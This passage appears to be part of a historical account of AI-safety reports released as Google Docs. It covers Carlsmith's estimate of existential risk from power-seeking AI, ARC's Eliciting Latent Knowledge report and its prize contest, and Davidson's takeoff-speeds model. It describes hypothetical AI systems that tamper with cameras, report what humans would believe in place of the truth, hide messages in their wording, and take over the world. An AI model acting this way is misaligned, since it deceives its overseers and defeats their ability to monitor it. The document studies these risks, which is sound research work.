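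Eli Lifland, a forecaster, posted his own review on the forums on 30 September 2022, and Carlsmith added it to the collection of reviews two weeks later. Ben Levinstein's review followed in July 2023. In October 2023 Carlsmith added the results of a survey of 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment had run the survey with money from Open Philanthropy.

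The forecasters completed almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, but with a new question about whether their multiplied estimates differed from what they would have said if asked directly about the conclusion, and in which direction. One of the main criticisms of the report's method had led to this question.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Three rows from the spreadsheet show how widely the reviewers' views differed. Daniel Kokotajlo works on AI forecasting and Ben Garfinkel on AI governance. David Thorstad is a philosopher and a co-editor of the Oxford book.

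| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, but they almost agree about when APS systems will be possible, and they give the same high probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from the premises about alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's, and disempowerment, where it is 190 times Thorstad's. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power, and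 he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

The breakdown shows that Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed about both timelines and alignment. Garfinkel had much longer timelines and was more optimistic about alignment, since he thought developers might find it easy to select for AI systems that do not seek power. One reader "guffawed" at Thorstad's total. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with extremely low probabilities, but that some of the figures did seem "pretty ridiculous".

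The figures in the last column were not all calculated the same way. Thorstad's and Garfinkel's are products of their premises, but Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, and he put his overall estimate higher, largely because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel wrote under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his 0.4% had surprised him and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of premises might have biased it downward. The spreadsheet still shows 0.4%, so the column includes Kokotajlo's correction for this problem but doesn't reflect Garfinkel's doubts.

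### Why inline comments would have been worse

For disagreement on this scale, the separate reviews and the spreadsheet were clearly better than margin comments. Carlsmith had announced the Doc as "viewable", so the public would not have seen any inline comments. Even with comment access, readers would have had to piece together Thorstad's position from remarks scattered over some 70 pages. In the reviews, people could make a whole argument under their own names, and readers could use the spreadsheet to find the step where two arguments diverged.

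Inline comments would have been better for criticizing particular sentences. Readers of the published reviews can't easily tell which objections led Carlsmith to change the report and which he answered but set aside. The acknowledgements name 22 people who gave input on earlier stages, including Garfinkel and Soares, but don't record their objections.

The spreadsheet also works best for people who accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. Soares did not, so some of his cells are empty. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty, and a single 95% for everything after that, which multiply to about 77%. He argued that survival requires many things to go right, so the long list of conditions should be a list of what survival requires.

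Lifland did fill in every column, and the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 30%. But he thought Carlsmith had made the risk look smaller by asking how a particular set of AI systems might cause a catastrophe. Lifland wanted forecasters to consider how humanity could reach a stable state in which nobody would release a dangerous system. If that is difficult, even one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and very high probabilities for some premises would be reasonable. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important, but thought aiming the report at the best possible future would bring in too many other risks. Lifland answered that one could ask which states were stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they were the best possible.

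Another dispute was over the word "planning", which gets only a phrase in Garfinkel's summary in the spreadsheet. In the comments, Garfinkel used the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that can search through more possible games to improve a move. Without search, it plays whatever its training has already settled, and Garfinkel would not call that planning in the strict sense. Carlsmith used a looser definition, under which a system plans if something like a simulation of outcomes helps determine what it does. He named the two ideas "Ben-planning" and "Joe-planning", and agreed that the strict kind brought extra dangers because a system could change its behaviour without new data.

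This affects the incentives premise, since the strict kind of planning may be useful for fewer tasks. The arXiv paper, posted six months after the reviews, has the same one-line definition of planning as the Google Doc. The more careful distinction appears only in the comments on LessWrong.

The reviewers weren't a representative sample either, so an average of the final column would mean very little. Carlsmith said in the same discussion that he had approached some because he expected them to disagree with him in one direction or the other. Others came from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, after he told its staff that he was open to reviews. A commenter was surprised to see no mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith said he would like more reviews from them, but learning their reactions in particular had not been the priority.

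Carlsmith's own figures may also have influenced the reviewers' answers more than the reviewers influenced one another. Four of the twelve people in the spreadsheet gave the same probability for incentives as he did, 80%. This could be a coincidence, since forecasters like round numbers, but one commenter who tried the exercise admitted having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". Rohin Shah avoided this in the Alignment Newsletter by choosing his probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%.

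The collection has the same version problem as the report. Carlsmith told Kokotajlo that two numbers in his replies had changed since Kokotajlo read them, and promised to edit another passage. In the spreadsheet, a reader reported a misspelling of the philosopher Christian Tarsney's name in cell A7. Somebody corrected it, and the name is now in A9 because rows for Levinstein and Lifland were added above it. Soares's post is tidier but incomplete. He did not want to clean up some of his quick replies to Carlsmith, so Bensinger summarised a few of them for publication.

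Of the ten reviews Carlsmith released in December 2021, seven had a lower overall estimate than his 5% and three had a higher one. Five months later he raised his own estimate to more than 10%, a change the collection doesn't explain.

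## The eliciting latent knowledge report of 2021, published as a Google Doc

On 14 December 2021, two days before Carlsmith released the reviews of his report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its own Google Doc, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). ARC presented it as its first technical report, not as a draft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu put their names, their organisation and the month under the title, as in an ordinary paper, and there is no warning in the opening pages that the text may change. Much later in the report they call it "very preliminary", but they seem to mean the ideas.

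ARC consisted only of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the time. Their co-author, Ajeya Cotra, had "collaborated extensively" on the writing, according to a footnote.

In the announcement, ARC also recommended the report as the clearest way to understand its work and mentioned that it was hiring. It hoped that answering questions under the post throughout December would explain the research in enough detail for readers to start doing it themselves. Within three weeks of the announcement, ARC was offering readers money to attempt the research.

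"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls itself "this post" in its opening sentence, "this report" in most other places, and "this article" in a footnote, so it's not surprising that papers refer to it in different ways.

### The vault and the camera

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The controls are too complicated for people, so an AI system operates them. Its central component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

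A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can produce just as good a video as one that stops the robber. Installing more cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled those as well. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also treats it as a bad sign if a vault's owners have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

To predict the video correctly after somebody has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to know the right answer, but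 then have to hope that it stays honest in situations they don't understand.

Two kinds of model would do well in that training. A **direct translator** finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and states them in human terms. A **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

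| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it after tampering with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and people cannot supply training data for that row because their own answers would be wrong.

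Let *s* be the predictor's internal state and *v(s)* the video it predicts, leaving the actions aside. The direct translator computes some function *T(s)*, and the human simulator computes *H(v(s))*. Training rewards answers that match the human labels. If *T(s)* = *H(v(s))* in every training case, both reporters get a perfect score, and the data don't favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

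Most of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities describing those dependencies. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in space. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter only has to find the diamond's position and see which human category it falls in. The worry is about predictors whose variables don't correspond so neatly to anything people think about.

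"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes Bayes nets as an unrealistic model of AI systems and people. It defends the simplification by arguing that a good training method should not fail just because a predictor happens to be a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy, realistic systems but fail on a clean one.

### A game that readers could join

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method could produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the scenario makes no sense or propose another method. A single conceivable failure, however unlikely, defeats a proposal, because the researchers wanted a method that would still work when AI systems had become much more capable than people.

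In one proposal, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool others watching the video. The operator then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watchers will get these cases wrong, which seems to solve the problem. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks the video for every trick a human could think of. It answers all the operator's cases correctly but misses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

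Other proposals penalise the reporter based on how it works internally. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator. The penalty fails if the predictor is so large and strange that translating from it is more complicated than simulating a person.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. An honest reporter could answer earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. It is then clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether he will steal it, so a reporter under pressure to answer early will say that it is safe.

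The breaker did not conclusively defeat every proposal. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out that someone might devise training data on which honesty is also the strategy that requires the least computation, and it leaves this for further research. Its authors would "like to see many more people tackle this problem head-on".

The game made it easy to respond to the report. A reader could propose a training method in a few paragraphs, without running an experiment, and get a specific reason why it would not work. By contrast, a reader who disagreed with Cotra's median date had to engage with trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, and Carlsmith's reviewers had to judge six premises. The game's weakness was that ARC set the rules, usually played the breaker, and decided who had won.

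### The prize contest

On 31 December, Christiano published counterexamples to some of the early proposals in a separate post. Three days later he opened a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The prizes, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ranged from $5,000 to $50,000.

An entry had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC reserved the top prize for ideas it had not considered that either looked promising enough or could only be broken with a new idea. It also gave $11,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest opened.

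To enter, people copied a Google Doc template, wrote their proposal in it, and shared it with ARC's email address. ARC asked for comment access so it could post any questions as inline comments in the entrants' documents, where the public would not see them.

The contest post listed nine features of the world that a proposal had to handle, taken from the report and from Christiano's post of 31 December. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could add the idea and its counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to address that counterexample too. In February 2022, someone who had read only the Google Doc would not have known all the current rules.

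Holden Karnofsky, whom the report thanks "especially" for comments, promoted the contest to a wider audience in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022). He explained the problem in everyday language and wrote that the contest existed mostly to help ARC find researchers to hire. He was trying it himself, although he could not win anything because he was on ARC's board.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) covered the 30 proposals that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received from 25 people before 14 January. ARC awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. In the comments on the forum copy, a winner of a retroactive prize estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea if he had not read a forum comment by Scott Viteri, so he suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize. He calculated this share using the Shapley value, a formula from game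 theory for dividing a joint reward. It averages the comment's value without the prizewinner, which was zero, and its value with him, which was half the idea. He believed that ARC had made the transfer.

In March, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reported a final count of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won $50,000.

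ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and answered each with a counterexample, so the results post reads like a continuation of the report. Three of the families give an idea of the range:

- **Reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state.** When tampering leaves the video unchanged, a human simulator gives the same answers as if nothing had happened, while a direct translator does not. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, and pick some story at random that fits the video.
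- **Reward reporters that are useful to another AI.** Honest answers should help a second AI guess what the predictor is calculating. But a reporter can also hide information for that AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check.
- **Penalise abrupt changes.** Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, a tiny change such as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, and the honest answers will jump as well.

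Entries that an existing counterexample could defeat generally got an honourable mention at most. ARC gave a prize when it had to assume something new and pessimistic about the world to defeat an entry. Hiding information in the wording of an answer did not count as new, because ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do that. An entry won a prize if it blocked this trick and forced the reporter to use a subtler one.

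ARC acknowledged that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that failing to win was not a reliable sign that an idea was bad. It was surprised by how much the entries overlapped with one another and with its own earlier thinking. ARC had said from the start that it wanted to reward people for understanding the problem as well as for finding new approaches, so the overlap was less disappointing than it would otherwise have been.

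ARC did not post all the submissions, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. Some did, and LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, lists several of them. The unposted submissions are in Google Docs that entrants shared with ARC, so the public record of most proposals is ARC's description of the family they belonged to.

### Where the explanations ended up

The same index page lists the five posts in which ARC ran the public exchange, with the number of LessWrong comments on each.

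| Date | Post | What it contains | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | *ARC's first technical report* | Link to the report; offer to answer questions | 90 |
| 31 December 2021 | *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* | Replies to early ideas | 10 |
| 3 January 2022 | *Prizes for ELK proposals* | Contest rules; list of counterexamples | 152 |
| 26 January 2022 | *ELK First Round Contest Winners* | Interim awards | 6 |
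| 9 March 2022 | *ELK prize results* | Final awards; families of proposals | 50 |

The contest post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, drew far more comments than the release post, perhaps because it repeated ARC's invitation to ask questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are". One reader commented with a summary of the problem and asked the others to "tell me how wrong I am (please)". He revised it as corrections came in, thanked a commenter who had helped, and dated the result 18 February 2022, leaving a more careful record of versions than the report itself has.

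Another exchange in that thread addressed the objection that developers could make the predictor use concepts people understand. A commenter explained that the most accurate predictor might be incomprehensible. A developer who insisted on human concepts could lose out to a competitor who did not, and ARC was looking for a method that would avoid this disadvantage.

Later in 2022 Christiano wrote more on the subject in posts such as *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and he answered questions about ARC's wider plans in comments under other people's posts. Readers who responded to the report in their own posts did not always get replies there. In August, Evan R. Murphy posted about his surprise at the report's argument against debate and a related alignment method, and the index page lists no comments on his post.

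Readers also wrote at least four introductions to the report between May and September 2022, evidently because some people found it hard to follow. They include a summary by Marius Hobbhahn and *A Bite Sized Introduction to ELK*.

### What the reviewers thought

Three people reviewed the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report for LessWrong's annual review, in which users look back at posts from an earlier year. Their reviews were about the report itself. All three thought it important, and one ranked it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community.

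The longest review came from someone who had entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley. The reviewer learned from the report how ARC did research, and junior researchers got a concrete problem to test themselves on. People held weekend retreats about it and discussed their proposals over lunch. The reviewer invited a friend to Berkeley to work on the problem, and the friend stayed and later did a research residency at Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the report, and quite plausibly more than 500, but this is an impression from one city where interest was unusually strong.

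The same reviewer had heard many people complain that the report was "long and dense", and suggested a glossary and more captions. Another reviewer called it extremely thorough and well-crafted, but admitted to having "bounced after reading the first few pages". The report has 114 footnotes, and one critic, writing as Miss Aligned AI in *ELK shaving* (2022), said it was a hundred pages long. She thought it let people feel they were making progress on an "incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space".

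The complaint about missing context is more debatable. The contestant compared the report to a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. People had asked whether solving ELK would solve the whole alignment problem, and how anyone would safely get such a powerful predictor. Christiano had answered some of these questions, but in comments elsewhere. The contestant also thought that if ARC had made its position clearer in the report, a debate with Nate Soares about whether ELK dealt with the core of alignment could have started sooner. Soares's posts appeared seven and nine months after the release.

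The report does discuss how ELK fits into a larger plan. It describes an imaginary AI called Cakey, trained to bake delicious cakes, which takes over the world and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. It then sketches four steps for building a safe version. ELK is only one of them, though ARC believed it contained much of the difficulty. The report also lists alignment problems it does not try to solve, such as the complexity of human values. This material was probably there from the beginning, since the announcement promised that the report would explain how the problem fitted into ARC's plan. But it comes after all the rounds of the game, so a reader who gave up early would not see it. The reviewer's point about the origin of the predictor is still valid, because the report mostly takes the predictor as given.

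The contestant also objected to the worst-case approach, preferring to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster, and found the report's reasons for rejecting anything with a single counterexample unconvincing. The report had argued that a worst-case method might be easier to find, because researchers could test ideas on paper against simple examples. The contest supports the report on speed, since ARC worked through nearly 200 proposals in about two months, which would have been impossible if each had needed an experiment. The contest was not designed to show whether the rejected proposals would have helped in practice.

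### Little of this went back into the document

One comment probably led to a correction. A reader suggested under the contest post that a sentence in the report should say "learned the direct translator". A copy of the report saved in May 2026 has those words in its section on computation time. Somebody seems to have made the change without marking it.

There is no sign of larger changes where one would expect them. The introduction does not mention the contest, and the section encouraging people to work on the problem ends with an invitation to join ARC, without linking to the 197 attempts others had already made. The counterexamples that ARC added during the contest are in the contest post and its comments. A thorough rewrite might also have broken links in that post, because its list of counterexamples points to particular sections of the report.

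Even small errors in the report have gone uncorrected. In May 2026, one sentence still began "So even though may not immediately be stuck", with "we" missing, although an editor could have fixed it in seconds at any time since 2021.

### Traces of other versions

Footnote 80 of the report mentions "an earlier version of this report" with a much broader range of examples, including deduction in propositional logic. This could be a private draft or the text that ARC first released. A private draft is more likely, because in the contest post of 3 January 2022 Christiano described the report's test cases as Bayes nets and mentioned deduction as something ARC considered "in practice". If the broader version was ever public, it was for less than three weeks.

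Footnote 112 also seems to concern the time before release, and it records a decision that would normally be visible only in drafts or emails. The authors had considered the title "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers they chose a term that they thought would mean more to people in machine learning. Ontology identification is the part of the problem that deals with matching an AI's concepts to human ones.

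In the copy from May 2026, footnote 76 compares an idea to an earlier proposal by Everitt but breaks off after "a proposal designed". Saving the Google Doc as plain text may have removed the rest, since it can lose figures and exponents, but the footnotes on either side are complete, and others run to several paragraphs without damage. An author may instead have left the sentence unfinished. In that case, nobody has tidied the footnote, but earlier versions may not have had the missing words either.

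In May 2022, *ELK shaving* criticised a paragraph on page 7 of the report by Christiano and colleagues, about asking an AI whether the camera shows what is really happening. That paragraph is still on page 7 in a copy saved in October 2025, so Christiano and colleagues had not added or removed much before that point in more than three years. They could still have changed individual words, or anything later in the document.

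The clearest sign of the report's age is a forecast in its introduction. Eliciting Latent Knowledge expresses optimism about making significant progress "within a year (by end of 2022)", and hope of being closer by then to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it so difficult. Later, Christiano gives a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the researchers' picture of the problem. The copies from 2025 and 2026 both still have the forecast in the introduction, with no note on how it turned out.

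One LessWrong reviewer believed the problem was still open. In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a paper on the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. The paper called formalising this habit an open problem "currently central" to ARC's approach to ELK, so the research had moved some way from the report's proposals. In April and May 2025 David Matolcsi was still writing about obstacles in ARC's agenda, in three posts. The index page lists them, but someone who had only the Google Doc would have no reason to look for them.

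## The takeoff speeds report of 2023, split between a web page and Google Docs

On 23 January 2023, Tom Davidson released a draft report on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability, in several linked Google Docs. Five months later, Open Philanthropy turned the summary into a page on its website and left the detailed parts in Google Docs.

In the release post, Davidson skipped the summary and listed conclusions he thought would hold even for readers who rejected his framework. One was that takeoff could last less than a year without any sudden jump in progress. Another was that AI's effect on the economy might lag behind its abilities. He guessed that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. But if the AI was aligned, businesses might need about ten years to go from actually using it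 for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. He called his probabilities "very much in flux", the phrase Cotra had used in 2020.

### From a gap in difficulty to a number of years

Davidson weighted tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. On the web page, he estimated that AI able to automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and about half of it goes to workers. He admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

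The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute people need to train AI that can do every cognitive task (AGI, or artificial general intelligence) than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The speed depends on three quantities:

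effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson went through several estimates, each allowing for something the previous one had left out:

- **Human investment only.** Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four takes eight years.
- **More realistic investment.** Further bottlenecks in research and spending lengthen this to about 12 years.
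- **Help from AI.** AI that can do some of the work speeds up research and the economy, which shortens takeoff to about five years.
- **Uncertain inputs.** A Monte Carlo analysis runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Its median is about three years.

The median is lower than five partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AGI turns out to be easy to train, the gap between it and weaker AI cannot be huge. The analysis also allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

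The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and Davidson thought that chimpanzees might be unable to do 20% of human work even if evolution had optimised them for it. Training an AI model three times larger on three times as much data would take roughly ten times the computation, which suggests a gap of only one order of magnitude. But AI is much better at some tasks than others. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, most of them in farming, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest.

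In the Google Doc *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one person who reviewed the report before its release argued that several of Davidson's estimates were lower bounds, so he should have given most weight to the largest instead of averaging them. Davidson acknowledged part of this objection in the release post, writing that the spread in difficulty among language benchmarks probably understated the gap across the whole economy.

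The reviewer also thought it was a mistake to multiply hardware by software, because this assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. In one comparison of two neural network designs, the newer one's advantage grew with computation. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the model would underestimate the newer design's benefit by a factor of about 150. The reviewer still thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity.

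### A model that readers could run

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, ran the simulations for the report and built a website where anyone could try the model. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the site has a "playground" for entering inputs, with graphs and tables of the results. It also has a mathematical description of the model and the results of a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples. A second Monte Carlo analysis assumes that AGI needs less computation.

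The reviewer had urged Davidson to present the model as the main product and to link to the playground early. The release post does this, and in it Davidson says the report accompanies and explains the site. Cotra had also let readers change her inputs, but only in a spreadsheet or a code notebook.

In the comments under *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo advised everyone to spend ten minutes trying different settings. He entered his own estimate of the computation AGI would need, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of Davidson's 10³⁶, and made some other changes. In the resulting run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the "singularity" arrived in mid-2028. Almost two years earlier, he had written a story about how he expected the next few years of AI to go, and the run was close enough to it that he tentatively adopted the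 result as part of the plot.

Another commenter thought Davidson's default was far too high. He believed most safety researchers would choose between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, and worried that funders were treating Cotra's weights as a justified default when they should have updated them. Davidson reported in the post that lowering his median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP would raise his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%.

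Each setting on the site also had a name, so readers could ask about a specific one in public without inline comments or page numbers. One reader questioned the "hardware adoption delay", the time between designing a chip and selling it, which Davidson had set at one year. The reader pointed out that a new chip factory might need machines from other factories that did not exist yet. Davidson agreed, and added that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

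Longer criticism appeared in separate posts, as it had with Carlsmith's report. Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson a review with five arguments for longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it on LessWrong.

### Where the numbers differ

The post, the web page and the model all give a typical takeoff of a few years. Their extremes differ more, partly because some figures come from the model and others from Davidson's judgement. He adjusted the model's results by eye to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and using advanced AI.

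| Source of the figure | 10% chance it is shorter than | Median | 90% chance it is shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, short summary | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Monte Carlo, long summary | 0.8 years | 3 years | 11 years |
| Davidson's judgement, web page | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |
| Davidson's judgement, release post | 3 months | 3 years | Not given |
| One run with his best-guess inputs | – | 5 years | – |

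The first two rows should be identical, since both summaries are on the same web page and describe the same analysis. Davidson may have rerun the simulation and updated only one summary. The last row could cause more confusion, because someone who correctly runs the playground with Davidson's best guesses should get a takeoff of about five years, not the three years in the abstract.

The units also differ. Davidson expressed the computation needed for AGI in terms of 2020 algorithms, while Epoch's description of the site refers to "2022 FLOP". Davidson thought algorithms were doubling in efficiency about once a year, so the same number would mean a requirement about four times higher if read in 2022 terms. This difference is minor because the plausible values span many orders of magnitude.

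The site's results may eventually differ from the report's. Epoch wrote that it was still developing the model and invited comments through its code repository on GitHub. The repository's change history is public, so readers could in principle trace a changed result to a specific code edit, which they could not do for a change in the Google Docs.

### The summary moves to the foundation's website

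The report was still a draft in March 2023, when the Centre for the Governance of AI hosted a talk about it. The event page, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, refers to Davidson's "draft paper". The web page of 27 June introduces a "four-part report" but contains only one of the parts.

| Part | Contents | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Part 0 | Short and long summaries | Web page; an older Google Doc |
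| Part 1 | Sections 2 to 5, on definitions, the basic method, investment and automation; appendices | Google Doc |
| Part 2 | Sections 6 to 8, on bottlenecks, the sensitivity analysis and limitations | Google Doc |
| Part 3 | Additional appendices | Google Doc |
| Further material | Supporting files | Google Drive folder |

This was a sensible place to divide the report, because Davidson did not recommend reading it from start to finish and treated the later parts as reference material on particular assumptions. In Part 1, headed *Takeoff speeds report*, he tells readers to start with the summaries and advises most of them to skip the first section, which covers other ways to measure takeoff. One is to compare how long the world economy takes to double with how long its next doubling takes. Since 1913, each doubling has taken more than half as long as the one before. Davidson expected AI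 to cause a couple of doublings that took only a third or a quarter as long.

The move left two copies of the summary online. In a version of Part 1 saved in October 2025, the "Link to summary" at the top leads to the foundation's website, but the table of contents entries for the short and long summaries still lead to the old Google Doc, *Part 0*. Readers of Part 1 could therefore see different text if only one copy were corrected.

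Open Philanthropy's page also directed readers to material in other formats. In the reading guide on a May 2024 copy of the page, Davidson recommends a video and the release post for non-technical readers. He advises moderately technical readers to alternate between the summaries and the interactive model, and says people with a background in growth economics might prefer a concise mathematical description, which was a separate post on LessWrong.

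### What the renaming changed

Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, its communications director explained that outsiders often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, or assumed it was just the foundation of its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The old name also referred to the foundation's unusual transparency. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but found this hard to keep up as it grew.

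The foundation rebuilt its website at the same time, and Davidson's page moved to the new address. The editor's note now at the top of the page doesn't specify which content may be outdated. The foundation does not seem to have revised the forecasts, although Crox's review found in 2025 that effective compute was growing much faster than the model assumed. The copies from May 2024 and July 2026 both give a median takeoff of about three years and a median date of 2043 for AGI. Davidson's "today" also still refers to a time when estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

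On the 2024 page, the short summary was section 0 and the long summary was section 1, and Part 1 picked up at section 2. The 2026 copy has no section numbers, so a reader who goes on to Part 1 may wonder where section 1 is. The reading guide's list is also missing after its introductory line, though this could be a fault in the saved copy.

A month before the foundation was renamed, the link in Part 1 to the summary pointed to the old Open Philanthropy address. If nobody has updated the link, it works only as long as the foundation forwards visitors to the new site. The announcement covers the new layout, colours and footnotes but contains no promise about old addresses. The summary's links to Parts 1 to 3 were safer, because their Google addresses don't contain the foundation's name.

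### Two reports that took different routes

By contrast, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's earlier report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), in full on its website on 25 March 2021. Davidson estimated the probability of AGI from how long people had been trying to build it, how many researchers had worked on it and how much computation they had used, without judging how close they were to succeeding. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036. On 26 March, in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, he directed EA Forum readers to the foundation's blog.

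That report is also in Google Docs. The title of its third part, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, includes the words "external/public draft 1", so Davidson evidently prepared at least this version for outside readers. The forum announcement linked to the website from the start, and the website had the whole report. The 2023 report didn't get a web page for five months, and that page had only the summary.

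In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same values for millions of years. Their forum post of the same name, dated 29 October 2022, contained a six-page summary with links to sections of a 40-page "linked document". This resembles Davidson's arrangement, but it is unclear from the post whether the document was a Google Doc.

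The research organisation Forethought now offers the complete report as a PDF dated October 2022. Somebody edited it later, since the forum post has Lukas Finnveden "works for Open Philanthropy" where the PDF has "worked". Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page lists the report under 8 October, three weeks before the forum post. The PDF is easier to save and cite than a set of Google Docs, but Forethought can replace the file on its website, so it is not a fixed version like an arXiv paper.

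## Why the authors used Google Docs and not arXiv

None of the authors seems to have explained publicly why they chose Google Docs over arXiv. Several did explain why they were releasing a draft, or why readers should be careful with it, but most of these explanations would apply equally to an arXiv preprint, since arXiv also accepts work that is not final. The practical reasons have to be inferred, and the best evidence is accounts by people who tried to move similar work to arXiv.

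### The reasons they gave

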